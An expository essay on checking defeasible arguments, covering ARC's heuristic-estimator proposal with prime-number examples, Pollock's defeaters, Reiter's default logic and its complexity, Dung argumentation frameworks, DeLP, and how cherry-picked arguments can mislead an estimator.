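# Non-monotonicity and the checking of defeasible arguments

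## Proofs, defeasible arguments and what checking means

Once someone has checked a mathematical proof, no later discovery can make the theorem false. Most good reasoning lacks this property. A new fact may force a doctor to withdraw a diagnosis, or a judge to withdraw a finding that a contract exists, even though neither made a mistake. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. Logicians and computer scientists, who have built formal systems for it since around 1980, call it non-monotonic. Newer questions are whether a machine could check defeasible arguments as it checks proofs, and what passing that check would establish.

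Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) approach that question through two examples about prime numbers in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests, but the examples don't require any knowledge of machine learning.

A twin prime pair consists of two primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random number x up to a large number N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same is true of x + 2. The probability that both are prime is very hard to calculate, but someone who knows of no connection between the two events can guess it by multiplying their probabilities. That gives 1/ln²N, or about N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows. If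 we treat each candidate pair as an independent draw, the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1.

The default here, the *presumption of independence*, is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. For quantities X and Y, this means guessing that the average of the product XY equals the product of their averages. Christiano and colleagues don't claim the rule is new, since the mathematician Terence Tao had stated it in essentially the same form in 2012. The heuristic arguments that interest them use ordinary valid deduction except where a default like this one fills a gap.

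Every line of the argument also applies to pairs (x, x + 1), so there should be about N/ln²N pairs of neighbouring primes below N and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. This conclusion fails once we add the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, which means 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons for doubting an estimate like this, one of which they call chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, a randomly chosen pair (x, x + 2) has about one chance in a hundred of being a twin prime, so the method predicts about one pair in that range. If the pairs behaved like independent draws, the range would contain none about 37% of the time. So finding none, or three, would be no reason to distrust the method.

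The other reason is defeasibility, the possibility that someone will notice a connection between the events that completely changes the estimate. The probability of 1 for neighbouring primes did not rule this out, because it covered only chance. The calculation assumes that the events are independent, so its result cannot include the risk that they are not. Including that risk would require a probability that somebody will some day find a relation, and the argument provides no way to compute one. "Probability 1" here means something like "certain, provided that nothing relevant has escaped notice".

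The twin prime estimate has needed correcting too, by arithmetic much like that which reduces the estimate for x and x + 1 to zero. If divisibility of x and x + 2 by a small prime p were independent, p would divide neither number with probability (1 − 1/p)². For p = 2 that is 1/4. But x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, so the real figure is 1/2, and the estimate doubles. For an odd prime p, the two numbers are never both multiples of p, so the real figure is 1 − 2/p, a little below what independence gives. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4 for p = 3, by 15/16 for p = 5, and by factors ever closer to 1 for larger primes. Altogether the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the real figure at p = 2 is zero, because one of the two numbers is always even. Parity therefore doubles the estimate in one case and reduces it to zero in the other, and nobody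 could have told which from the form of the original argument.

A well-known conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood implies that no further corrections for twin primes matter in the long run. The numerical evidence agrees with the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

Parity is a fairly obvious thing to overlook. Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, is a subtler case. Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption of independence to it by asking how likely a number is to be both a sum of two nth powers and an nth power itself. For n = 4, they get a 2.8% chance that any solution exists, and then improve the estimate in steps. Checking a single small case lowers it to 2.3%, and noticing that every solution can be scaled up to give larger ones lowers it to 1.4%. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers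 raises it to 1.7%, and looking at remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. Each of these considerations is sound, but some lower the estimate and others raise it.

For n = 3 the same method gives probability 1 that a solution exists, which is wrong. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but a search finds none. Under the method, an empty search has a 5% probability, so this is only weak evidence against the argument. An algebraic identity that turns any solution into a new, larger one overturns it. More careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise in this way from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions there are none of any size, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. Spotting the identity is much easier than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a casual reader of the heuristic argument would not think of it.

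Such arguments still have some value. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. The naive heuristic predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies showed that Euler was wrong. The smallest example has d = 422,481. From a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a heuristic argument they would accept for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They rightly warn against taking the figure too seriously, because it measures how often a persuasive argument exists, and a persuasive argument can be wrong, as the n = 3 argument was.

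### Monotonicity and defeaters

In logic, the difference between these arguments and proofs is that deductive consequence is *monotonic*. If a set of premises entails a conclusion, so does every larger set that includes those premises (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). Suppose that all the shops in a street close on Sundays, that the bakery is in that street, and that today is Sunday. It follows that the bakery is closed. This still follows if we add the premise that it is raining, or even that the baker is selling bread at this moment. Anyone who wants to reject the conclusion now has to reject one of the original premises, perhaps the claim about all the shops.

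A *defeasible argument* is one whose conclusion can be given up while every premise is kept. The philosopher John Pollock did much to develop the theory of such arguments, and his standard example, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, concerns swans. A traveller has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. In Australia she sees a black one. She must give up her conclusion, but it is still true that each of the earlier swans was white.

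Pollock calls a consideration that overturns an argument a *defeater*, and distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater, such as the black swan, gives a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Suppose an ornithologist called Herbert tells the traveller that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has given her no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert could still be right by accident, but his word is no longer a reason to believe him.

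If Herbert's testimony was the only objection to her original conclusion, Simon's remark also reinstates that conclusion. An argument can be defeated and later reinstated without any change to its premises or steps, because its standing depends on which other arguments have been made, including arguments about those arguments. Formal systems such as Ray Reiter's default logic of 1980 give rules for working out which arguments prevail. Such rules are needed beyond philosophers' examples about birds. *Nonmonotonic Logic* (Straßer 2025) lists the interpretation of experiments and medical diagnosis among the places where people reason defeasibly.

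Arguments about primes can face both kinds of defeater. Parity undercuts the argument about neighbouring primes, since the two events are not independent, and also rebuts it, since parity implies that there is only one such pair. In the twin prime case, parity only undercuts the argument. The independence step was wrong as stated, but parity is not evidence against the conclusion that there are infinitely many twin primes.

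The swan example is misleading in one respect, because the traveller learned a new fact about the world. Someone who notices that every second number is even learns only what the definition of a prime number already fixed. In mathematics the premises stay the same while people work out more arguments. The failure of monotonicity that matters for mathematical heuristics therefore occurs when new arguments are added to the same premises, and it affects a reasoner with complete information but limited time as much as anyone else.

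### Verifiers and estimators

To understand what it would mean for a program to check an argument of this kind, it helps to start with the familiar case of proofs. Christiano and colleagues describe a *proof verifier* as an efficient program that takes a statement and a purported proof of it, and outputs "proved", "disproved" or "undecided". "Undecided" means only that the text supplied was neither a valid proof nor a valid disproof. However many invalid proofs of a theorem a verifier receives, its output gives no evidence about whether the theorem is true.

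A *heuristic estimator* is their counterpart for heuristic arguments. It is also an efficient program, but it takes a statement and a *set* of arguments and returns a probability between 0 and 1. More generally, it returns a best guess at the value of any mathematically defined quantity, such as the number of twin primes below N. Even with no arguments it must return a default, which can be very crude. For instance, a program that treats "this holds for every number" as an endless list of independent claims will give nearly every such statement probability zero until someone supplies an argument.

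A logical circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and similar gates that turns a string of bits into a single bit. Suppose an estimator is used to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. It is first given an argument proving that the output is 1 exactly when ten intermediate bits are all 1, where each of the ten is 1 half the time and they have no apparent connection. A reasonable estimator should put the frequency at about 1 in 1,024. It is then given a second argument, which proves that two of the ten bits are almost always equal. That leaves in effect nine conditions to meet, so the estimate should rise to about 1 in 512. The first argument contained no error, and its proof about the ten bits still stands.

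The main difference between the two programs is that one takes a single proof as input and the other takes a set of arguments. A verifier's output depends only on the statement and the proof it is given. If the proof system is consistent, then once the verifier has accepted a proof of a statement, no other document can make it output "disproved" for that statement. One valid proof is therefore enough, no matter who supplied it or why. With heuristic arguments, however, Alice can point out a good reason to think a statement true while Bob points out a good reason to think it false, and both can be right about their reasons. The program has to combine their arguments, and the number it returns may change when Carol adds another.

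Combining defeasible arguments may take work. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a network whose one-way links carry numerical weights. Each round trip that visits every point exactly once has a value, the product of the weights along it, and the goal is to estimate the sum of these values. One can estimate it from the average weight of the links leaving each point, or from the average weight of the links entering it. Both methods are sensible, but their answers can differ even in sign. Applying the presumption of independence again combines the two estimates, and for many kinds of network the result is more accurate than either alone. When the weights are very unequal, however, it can be much less accurate than a crude guess from the overall average. Another argument explains this failure and supplies a correction. At no stage could anyone have concluded from the arguments already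 found that there would be no more.

An estimator also differs from Pollock's traveller in that it has to return a number, whereas she can stop having an opinion when an undercutting defeater removes her only reason for a belief. A warning that two events might be related, in some unspecified direction, gives the estimator no way to calculate a new estimate. To change the estimate sensibly, a defeater has to both undermine an assumption and suggest an alternative figure, as the parity argument does.

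When a proof verifier confirms that a proof is valid, it also establishes that the claim is true. For heuristic arguments, these are separate tasks. A program can check that a heuristic argument's deductions are valid and that its gaps are filled only by permitted defaults, but the claim may still be false. Even a valid argument is not guaranteed to bring the estimate closer to the truth, so someone could cherry-pick valid arguments to push the estimate in a chosen direction.

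All this describes a specification, and it is easy to write a program that fails to meet it. Christiano and colleagues consider an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint between the best of each. Let A and B be two hard-to-compute quantities, each either 0 or 1. Exactly one of the four possible combinations of values occurs, so their probabilities must add up to 1. If nothing further can be proved about A and B, the midpoint rule gives each combination a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2. Christiano and colleagues list six modest requirements for an estimator, among them that its guesses add up properly and that repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six.

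### Why ask this of neural networks

An AI safety organisation might want such a program because developers mostly judge a neural network by running it on examples, which is a poor way to learn about very rare failures or about inputs unlike any they have tried. A formal proof would cover every input, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that proofs about large networks are out of reach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must put a worst-case bound on every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and that the guarantee gets looser as these bounds pile up. Often one must also show that some troublesome structure is absent, which is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians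 expect it. ARC's view that large networks will defeat proof is a judgement, not a theorem, but it is why ARC seeks explanations of network behaviour that a machine can check and that remain open to revision. The work continues in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which concerns simple networks with random weights and cites the 2022 proposal.

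Christiano and colleagues place formal heuristic arguments in a two-by-two table. It classifies explanations by whether a human can understand them or a machine can verify them, and by whether their results are confident and final or uncertain and defeasible. Formal proof is machine-verifiable and final. Interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms what a network is doing, is understandable and defeasible. For example, a researcher who has traced how one component detects curves assumes that no other component cancels it out, and must drop that assumption if someone finds one that does. Formal heuristic arguments are machine-verifiable and defeasible. The cell for understandable and final explanations is blank. A short textbook proof would presumably belong there, but nobody expects one for a large neural network.

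## What logics of defeasible reasoning show about the cost of checking

Logicians have been designing programs that reason defeasibly since the 1970s, and they have worked out in some detail how much computation such programs need. These programs accept or reject claims, whereas a heuristic estimator, a more recent proposal, would return a number. But this work is still the best evidence available on how hard it is to check an argument that something else might overturn.

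Much of this work starts from an example about a bird called Tweety. Suppose we want a program to hold that birds fly and that penguins do not. We can't give it the rule "all birds fly", because penguins are birds. Raymond Reiter pointed out in *On Reasoning by Default* that listing the exceptions in the rule leaves the program unable to conclude that an ordinary bird flies. If the rule is that every bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on, the program must first prove that Tweety is not a penguin, and it can't prove that just from the fact that she is a bird.

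### A default rule at work

Reiter's solution was a new kind of inference rule. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated the conclusions of such rules as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. The journal version of 1980 is the one people usually cite. A default rule has the form

A : B / C

and means "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, conclude C". A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the consequent. (A rule may have several justifications.) The rule about birds is

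bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

so a bird flies if nothing rules out its flying.

A default theory consists of some rules like this and some facts. In this example, the facts are that Tweety is a bird, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. An *extension* is a set of beliefs that a reasoner could reasonably settle on, given the theory. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, present Reiter's definition, which amounts to a test of a candidate set of beliefs, S. You start from the facts alone and derive whatever ordinary logic allows, adding the consequent of each default whose prerequisite you have derived and whose justification is consistent with S. If you end up with exactly S, it is an extension.

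An extension always consists of the facts, the consequents of some of the defaults, and whatever follows from them, so only two candidates need testing for Tweety. The first leaves out "Tweety flies". Flying is consistent with that set, so the default applies, the test returns a larger set, and the candidate fails. The second includes "Tweety flies", and the test returns it unchanged, so it is the only extension. The program therefore concludes that Tweety flies. Since no penguin flies, it also concludes that she is not a penguin, a premise it could not prove when it had to go through a list of exceptions.

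Adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin makes the candidate that includes "Tweety flies" contradictory. No justification is consistent with a contradictory set, so the default no longer applies, the test returns only the facts and their consequences, and the candidate fails. The candidate without the default conclusion passes, and it includes "Tweety does not fly". The program has withdrawn the conclusion that Tweety flies, even though the rule about birds and the facts that supported the conclusion remain unchanged.

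### Why no step stands on its own

A verifier can check a line of an ordinary proof by looking only at the earlier lines it cites and the rule it claims to follow. This isn't enough for "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies", which stops being legitimate once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, even though the fact and rule it cites stay the same. To check this inference, a program has to confirm that its knowledge base doesn't imply that Tweety can't fly. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, describe a program that works backwards from a goal through the default rules. After finding a chain of rules that reaches the goal, the program must still verify that its assumptions are consistent with all the formulas in force.

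Looking for a stored entry is not enough to establish that a default applies. Reiter gives the example of an airline travel system that assumes, in the absence of other information, that a customer's home town is Palo Alto. Even if the database has no entry for John Doe's home town, it may contain his employer's location and a rule that people live where their employer is located. The program may assume Palo Alto only after it has tried and failed to deduce a home town from all the information it has.

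The definition of an extension widens the check further, because a justification must be consistent with the final set of beliefs, including whatever the other defaults contribute. Brewka and colleagues note that in the worst case a program must examine every default before it can be sure that a theory has an extension. Some theories have none, such as one whose only rule is "if nothing rules out that the bakery is closed, conclude that it is open". No set of beliefs can be an extension of this theory, because the rule applies and adds "the bakery is open" to any set that leaves it out, while in any set that includes it the rule is blocked and nothing else supports the belief.

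Other theories have several extensions. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so if John is both a Quaker and a Republican, he is a pacifist in one extension and not in another. A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one extension, and a *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what belongs to all of them. If the theory contained only the rule about Quakers, a sceptical reasoner would conclude that John is a pacifist. Adding the rule about Republicans leaves that extension unchanged but creates a second one in which he is not a pacifist, so the sceptical reasoner has to withdraw the conclusion.

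Even approving the rules one at a time is unsafe. "High-school dropouts are typically adults" and "adults are typically employed" both seem reasonable, but together they imply that a typical dropout has a job. Reiter and Criscuolo block this inference by rewriting the second rule so that it does not apply to known dropouts. Reiter had earlier claimed that all naturally occurring defaults have the simple form of the rule about birds, in which the justification and the consequent are the same statement. The 1980 paper concedes that this is true only if one ignores how the rules interact.

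### What the check costs

First-order logic, which can make statements about all birds or all numbers, is *semi-decidable*. If a statement follows from some premises, a program that searches systematically for a proof will eventually find one, but if the statement does not follow, the search may run for ever. Reiter showed that first-order default logic lacks even this guarantee, as Brewka and colleagues report. "Tweety flies" follows by default only if there is no proof that she doesn't, and a search for a proof cannot in general confirm that none exists.

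Default logic has no one-sided search procedure, so it cannot have a format for written certificates in which every consequence of a default theory has a certificate, nothing else has one, and a program, however slow, can tell genuine certificates from fakes. If such a format existed, a second program could test all possible texts in order of length and stop at the first genuine certificate, which would be a one-sided search procedure. Reiter did develop what he called a complete proof theory for theories whose defaults all have the simple form. Its proofs do not contradict this result, because someone still has to establish the consistency conditions separately.

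The difficulty is milder in propositional logic, where statements combine a finite number of yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not". A program can always get the answer by trying every combination, so what matters is how long it takes. Complexity theorists classify such problems partly by the form of the question. In an NP problem, the question is whether something exists that is quick to check, such as a proof of a given statement in at most a thousand lines. Anyone who has such a proof can settle the question by presenting it. In a coNP problem, the question is whether something holds in every case, so one counterexample is enough for a "no".

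The second level of the polynomial hierarchy combines the two forms. It includes the class Σ₂ᵖ, where the problem is to decide whether there is an x such that a condition holds for every y, and the class Π₂ᵖ, where the problem is to decide whether for every x there is a y that meets the condition. Gottlob (1992), in *Complexity Results for Nonmonotonic Logics*, proved that in propositional default logic, deciding whether a theory has an extension, or whether some extension contains a given claim, is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether every extension contains the claim is complete for Π₂ᵖ. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is as hard as anything in it. When the problem is to decide whether some extension contains the claim, x is a choice of which defaults to apply, and the y's are the combinations of true and false values that a checker must consider to confirm what follows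 from that choice.

The interaction of defaults adds difficulty beyond that of ordinary logic. Brewka and colleagues separate the two by imagining a theorem prover that decides any question of ordinary logical consequence in a single step. Even with this prover, default reasoning would be as hard as the hardest problems in NP or coNP. Thomas and Vollmer, in a survey that also covers John McCarthy's rival system of circumscription, report that each of the non-monotonic logics they consider is harder than ordinary propositional logic.

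These results concern the worst case, and they assume, as nearly all specialists do, that the levels of the hierarchy are different. They don't show that a typical defeasible argument is hard to check. Programs can reason quickly with some restricted kinds of default theory, though the restrictions have to limit how the defaults interact as well as the formulas they contain. Although default logic is harder to reason with than classical logic in the worst case, it can express some bodies of knowledge exponentially more briefly.

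The difference in form does carry over to heuristic arguments. An expert can establish "there is a proof" for a checker by supplying the proof. "There is an argument that survives every reply" is harder to establish, because even with the argument in hand the checker still has to deal with the replies, and in general no short document is likely to cover them all. An opponent could supply the replies instead, as in debate, where longer exchanges can settle harder problems, up to those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

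### When the arguments are given

Default logic tests whole sets of beliefs, and the individual arguments are hard to see in it. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed setting aside what arguments contain and looking only at which of them attack which. García and Simari, in *Defeasible Logic Programming An Argumentative Approach*, describe his *argumentation framework* as a pair, made up of the set of all possible arguments and the attack relation between them. It is natural to draw one as a graph, with an arrow for each attack. Here are three arguments:

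- A: Tweety flies, because she is a bird.
- B: Tweety does not fly, because the zoo's register lists her as a penguin.
- C: The register is unreliable, because somebody mixed up its pages last week.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Dung's *grounded* semantics evaluates such a graph of attacks in rounds. It accepts every argument that has no attacker, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, then ignores the rejected arguments and repeats until nothing changes. Here, the first round accepts C and rejects B, and the second accepts A, whose only attacker was B. Every round except the last settles at least one argument, so there is at most one more round than there are arguments. The calculation therefore takes polynomial time and is easy for a computer even on large graphs.

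Suppose the keeper of the register denies that anybody mixed up the pages, so that B now attacks C as well. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded method accepts none. *Preferred* semantics instead uses sets of arguments that meet three conditions. No member attacks another, every outside attacker is attacked by some member, and the set cannot be enlarged without breaking the first two conditions. The preferred sets here are {A, C} and {B}. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts only arguments that are in every preferred set, also accepts none.

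The two methods give different results when a conclusion holds whichever of two conflicting arguments is right. Suppose one keeper argues that Tweety is a penguin and another that she is an ostrich. These arguments attack each other, and both attack the argument that she flies. A builder argues that an open-topped pen will hold her, and only the argument that she flies attacks this one. The grounded method still accepts none of these arguments. There are two preferred sets, one for each keeper, and both contain the builder's argument. A sceptical reasoner can therefore approve the pen without knowing whether Tweety is a penguin or an ostrich.

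This seems the better answer, but a program has to reason by cases to get it, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Thirty unrelated pairs of mutually attacking arguments, sixty arguments in all, give more than a billion preferred sets. Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that deciding sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the same class as sceptical reasoning in propositional default logic. A sceptically accepted argument must belong to every preferred set, and even to confirm that one set is preferred, a checker has to show that no larger set containing it can defend itself.

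Grounded semantics is an efficient way to check defeasible arguments only once someone has provided the graph, which by Dung's definition must contain all possible arguments. A checker sees only the ones that somebody supplied. If nobody mentions C in the original example, the same method rejects A, even when carried out without error. If nobody mentions B either, it accepts A because no objection has been supplied.

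Treating the supplied arguments as complete is itself a default of the kind Reiter calls the closed-world assumption. If an airline's schedule shows no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, we conclude that the airline doesn't have one. This is reasonable because the airline means the schedule to be complete. If the people who compiled it had left out a flight from Vancouver to Chicago because they didn't know whether there was one, we would have no good reason to conclude that there wasn't.

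Nobody has a complete list of the arguments about prime numbers. The independence argument for infinitely many neighbouring primes is acceptable in a graph that contains no other argument, but adding the parity argument defeats it. A fast method of evaluating graphs does not help find the parity argument.

### Building the graph by search

A program could instead look for the objections itself. In García and Simari's Defeasible Logic Programming (DeLP), a program consists of facts, strict rules such as "all chickens are birds", and defeasible rules such as "birds usually fly". An argument for a claim is a minimal set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, yields the claim without contradiction.

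One example in DeLP is Tina, a scared chicken. One argument concludes that she flies because she is a bird, a second that she doesn't because chickens usually don't, and a third that she does because scared chickens usually do. DeLP can choose between conflicting arguments by specificity, a criterion that favors an argument that uses more information or reaches its conclusion more directly. By this criterion, the second argument beats the first, and the third beats the second.

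To decide a claim, DeLP builds what García and Simari call a *dialectical tree*, with an argument for the claim at the top and every argument's defeaters directly below it. The program then marks the tree from the bottom up. An argument is defeated if at least one of the arguments directly below it is undefeated, and otherwise it is undefeated. The claim is *warranted* if the argument at the top is undefeated. In Tina's case, the argument from being a bird is at the top, the argument from being a chicken is below it, and the argument from being a scared chicken is at the bottom. The scared-chicken argument has no defeaters, so it is undefeated. The chicken argument is therefore defeated, which leaves the bird argument undefeated, so the claim that Tina flies is warranted.

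The trees also need rules about which replies are allowed, partly to keep them finite. An argument may not return to defend itself, and the arguments on each side must be consistent with one another. There is also a rule for ties. Hobbes is a tiger, which is a reason to think he is dangerous, but he is also a baby and a pet, which are two separate reasons to think he isn't. Specificity does not rank these reasons. If the pet argument could answer the tiger argument, "not dangerous" would win just by having two arguments to one, so DeLP allows only a strictly better argument to answer one that tied with the argument it attacked. García and Simari say that different rules would give different results, so a verdict depends on the rules as well as on the facts.

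In DeLP, checking that a claim can be derived from the rules resembles proof checking. A verifier could check the derivation line by line, and derivation is monotonic, so adding to the program never invalidates it. But the derivation counts as an argument only if its rules are consistent with all the facts and strict rules, so a new fact can disqualify it. Whether the claim is warranted depends on every relevant argument the program can construct.

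Rejecting an argument can be quicker than accepting it. Once the program finds one undefeated defeater, it can reject the argument without checking the others. To accept the argument, it has to establish that every defeater is itself defeated. García and Simari illustrate this with a search that first produces a line of five arguments, each defeating the one before. The fifth is undefeated, so the fourth falls, the third stands, the second falls and the first stands. The program still has to check for other defeaters, and it finds an undefeated one for the third argument. The third argument now falls, so the second stands and the first falls. The first could still stand again if the search turned up a new undefeated defeater for the second.

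### New facts and further reasoning

The program received no new information during that search. Pollock calls this kind of reversal diachronic. In a synchronic reversal, a conclusion is defeated by a new fact, such as the news that Tweety is a penguin. Pollock calls a belief *justified* if the reasoning done so far supports it, so more reasoning can change whether it is justified. He calls it *warranted* if it would still have support after all possible reasoning from the same information, so only new information can change whether it is warranted.

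Heuristic arguments in mathematics are diachronically defeasible. Someone who had not yet thought of parity could be justified, though not warranted, in believing that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1.

Default logic, preferred semantics and DeLP all formalize something like warrant. Extensions, preferred sets and fully marked trees describe where reasoning ends up once every relevant argument has been considered, and the complexity results measure how much computation it takes to get there. In arithmetic there are infinitely many possible arguments, and an efficient estimator cannot process them all. It returns a best guess from the arguments it has received, which is closer to justification than to warrant. The lower bounds for default logic do not apply to it directly, because it never has to establish that no further reply exists. But its answer depends on which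 arguments people chose to give it and which they left out.

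## How selected arguments mislead a heuristic estimator

Suppose an estimator is asked for the sum of 100 quantities, each equal to +1 or −1, whose formulas are hard to work out. With no argument in favour of either sign, it guesses 0 for each term and 0 for the total. If the signs behave like coin flips, the total has a standard deviation of 10. Now suppose an arguer works out all 100 terms, finds that 50 are positive, and gives the estimator correct calculations of only those 50. The estimator still guesses 0 for each of the other terms, so it returns 50, although the true sum is 0.

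That is an error of five standard deviations, and the estimator's own measure of uncertainty does not reflect it. The sum of the 50 missing terms has a standard deviation of about 7, so the estimator's uncertainty has fallen even though its estimate has become much worse.

In an appendix on this kind of cherry-picking, Christiano and colleagues say they expect that someone trying to mislead an estimator will usually succeed. In their examples, the estimator changes its guess about a term only when it receives a calculation of that term, and its estimate of the total then changes by the difference between the calculated value and the old guess. They call this a deductive update. An inductive update would also revise the guesses about the other terms. For example, someone who picked 1,000 terms at random from an enormous sum and found that each was 7 could reasonably conclude that nearly all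 the rest were 7 too.

Inductive updates depend on how the terms were chosen, but a deductive update is valid for any term in the sum, regardless of why someone calculated it. Selected terms therefore mislead a deductive estimator less, though its estimate is still wrong by 50. An inductive estimator that treated the 50 positive terms as a random sample would estimate a total near 100.

A simple sum shows the same effect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without any calculations, a sensible guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in all. The true total is 78. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. An arguer who reveals only those nine raises the estimate to 109.5, and one who reveals only the other eleven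 lowers it to 58.5.

The error grows with the number of terms. Suppose n terms of equal size have random signs, and their sum has standard deviation ε. Each term then has size ε/√n. About half the terms are positive, and revealing only the positive ones moves the estimate by n/2 × ε/√n, or ε√n/2. With 100 terms of ±1, the estimate moves by about 50, as before. With a million such terms, the standard deviation is 1,000 and the estimate moves by about 500,000. Somebody would then have to reveal about 499,000 of the terms the arguer left out to bring the estimate within one standard deviation of the truth.

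Selected arguments can distort an estimate of the number of twin primes in the same way. The corrected heuristic, summed over individual numbers, predicts about 214 twin prime pairs below 10,000, and the actual count is 205. An arguer could prove that each of the 205 is a twin prime pair without mentioning the thousands of candidates that fail. The estimator would raise the probability of each proven pair from a small value to 1 and leave the other probabilities unchanged, so its estimate would rise to about 410.

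### Sums that never settle

One might hope that enough arguments would eventually bring the estimate to the right value and keep it there. Christiano and colleagues show that this can fail with the infinite sum

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern, and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1.

If we treat the signs as coin flips, the variance of X is the sum of 1/x²ˢ over all x. This sum is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so X is finite with probability 1. But about half the signs are positive, so the positive terms alone add up to roughly half the sum of 1/xˢ, which is infinite because s is less than 1. The negative terms likewise add up to minus infinity, and X is finite only because the positive and negative terms keep cancelling along the series. An arguer who reveals positive terms and skips negative ones can therefore drive the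 estimate as high as they like. Whatever terms the estimator has already received, enough positive terms remain to raise the estimate further, and enough negative terms remain to bring it down.

For s = 2/3, the variance is about 3.6 and the standard deviation about 1.9. If an arguer went through roughly the first 300,000 terms and revealed only the positive ones, about half of them, the estimate would rise to about 100. It would be off by about fifty standard deviations even though every revealed term was correct. If the arguer revealed all of those terms, the estimator could get very close to the truth, because the sum of the remaining terms would have a standard deviation of only about 0.2.

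### Why a proven bound does not help

The trouble might seem to arise because the infinite sum has no provable upper or lower bound. If a quantity provably lay between −1 and 1, cherry-picking could do only limited harm, and the estimate might settle.

To test this, Christiano and colleagues take the series with s = 2/3 and clip its running totals, replacing any total above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. They define X as the value that the clipped totals approach. (Their formal definition also gives X a value if the totals never settle.) X lies between −1 and 1 by definition.

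Suppose an arguer reveals terms that add up to less than −100. For the full series to be above −1, the remaining terms would have to add up to more than 99, but the standard deviation of their sum is at most 1.9. The estimator should give this a probability well below 1%, and so return a value of about −0.99 or lower. Someone else can now reveal enough positive terms to bring the revealed total above 100, and by the same reasoning the estimator should return more than 0.99. Each swing requires searching more terms. Going from 100 down to −100 means searching about the first 2.4 million, and going back up means searching about 8 million. But neither side runs out of terms, so the estimate can go back and forth forever, whatever the true value of X. Having two opposed arguers take turns does not solve the problem either.

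The bound limits the error to at most 2, but this helps little when the question has a yes-or-no answer. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so an arguer who can move it from nearly 0 to nearly 1 has almost complete control over the estimate.

Bounds can also conflict with the revealed terms. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is a sum with one term for each way of choosing one entry from every row so that no two share a column. Each term is the product of the chosen entries. For one well-known family of grids, there is a short proof that the permanent is never negative, yet a selection of its terms may well add up to a negative number. The estimator could return 0, but that would mean assuming the missing terms exactly cancel the revealed ones. Christiano and colleagues find this unsatisfying and know of a better rule only for special selections.

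### Allowing for how the arguments were chosen

A person who received 50 positive terms and no negative ones would ask who had sent them. Christiano and colleagues name essentially the same remedy. To get a robust estimate from arguments that may be cherry-picked, one needs reasonable beliefs about how they were selected and must treat the selection itself as evidence. For instance, if an arguer chose the argument that would raise the estimate most, his choice also shows that he found no stronger one.

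Selection can reverse the meaning of an argument. Suppose an arguer has worked out all 100 terms, each +1 or −1, wants the estimate to be high, and may reveal up to ten of them. If he reveals ten positive terms, we learn almost nothing about the total, since practically any hundred coin flips include ten heads. If he reveals only three, he presumably had no more, in which case the total is 3 − 97 = −94. An estimator that adds up the terms it receives would return 10 in the first case and 3 in the second.

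The estimator cannot make this correction, because its only inputs are a quantity and a set of arguments. Suppose two people submit the same five positive terms from a sum of 100. The first chose five positions in advance and reported the terms there, whatever their signs. The second calculated all 100 terms and picked five positive ones. The best estimate of the total is 5 in the first case and almost exactly 0 in the second, but the estimator has to return the same number in both cases because it receives the same five calculations.

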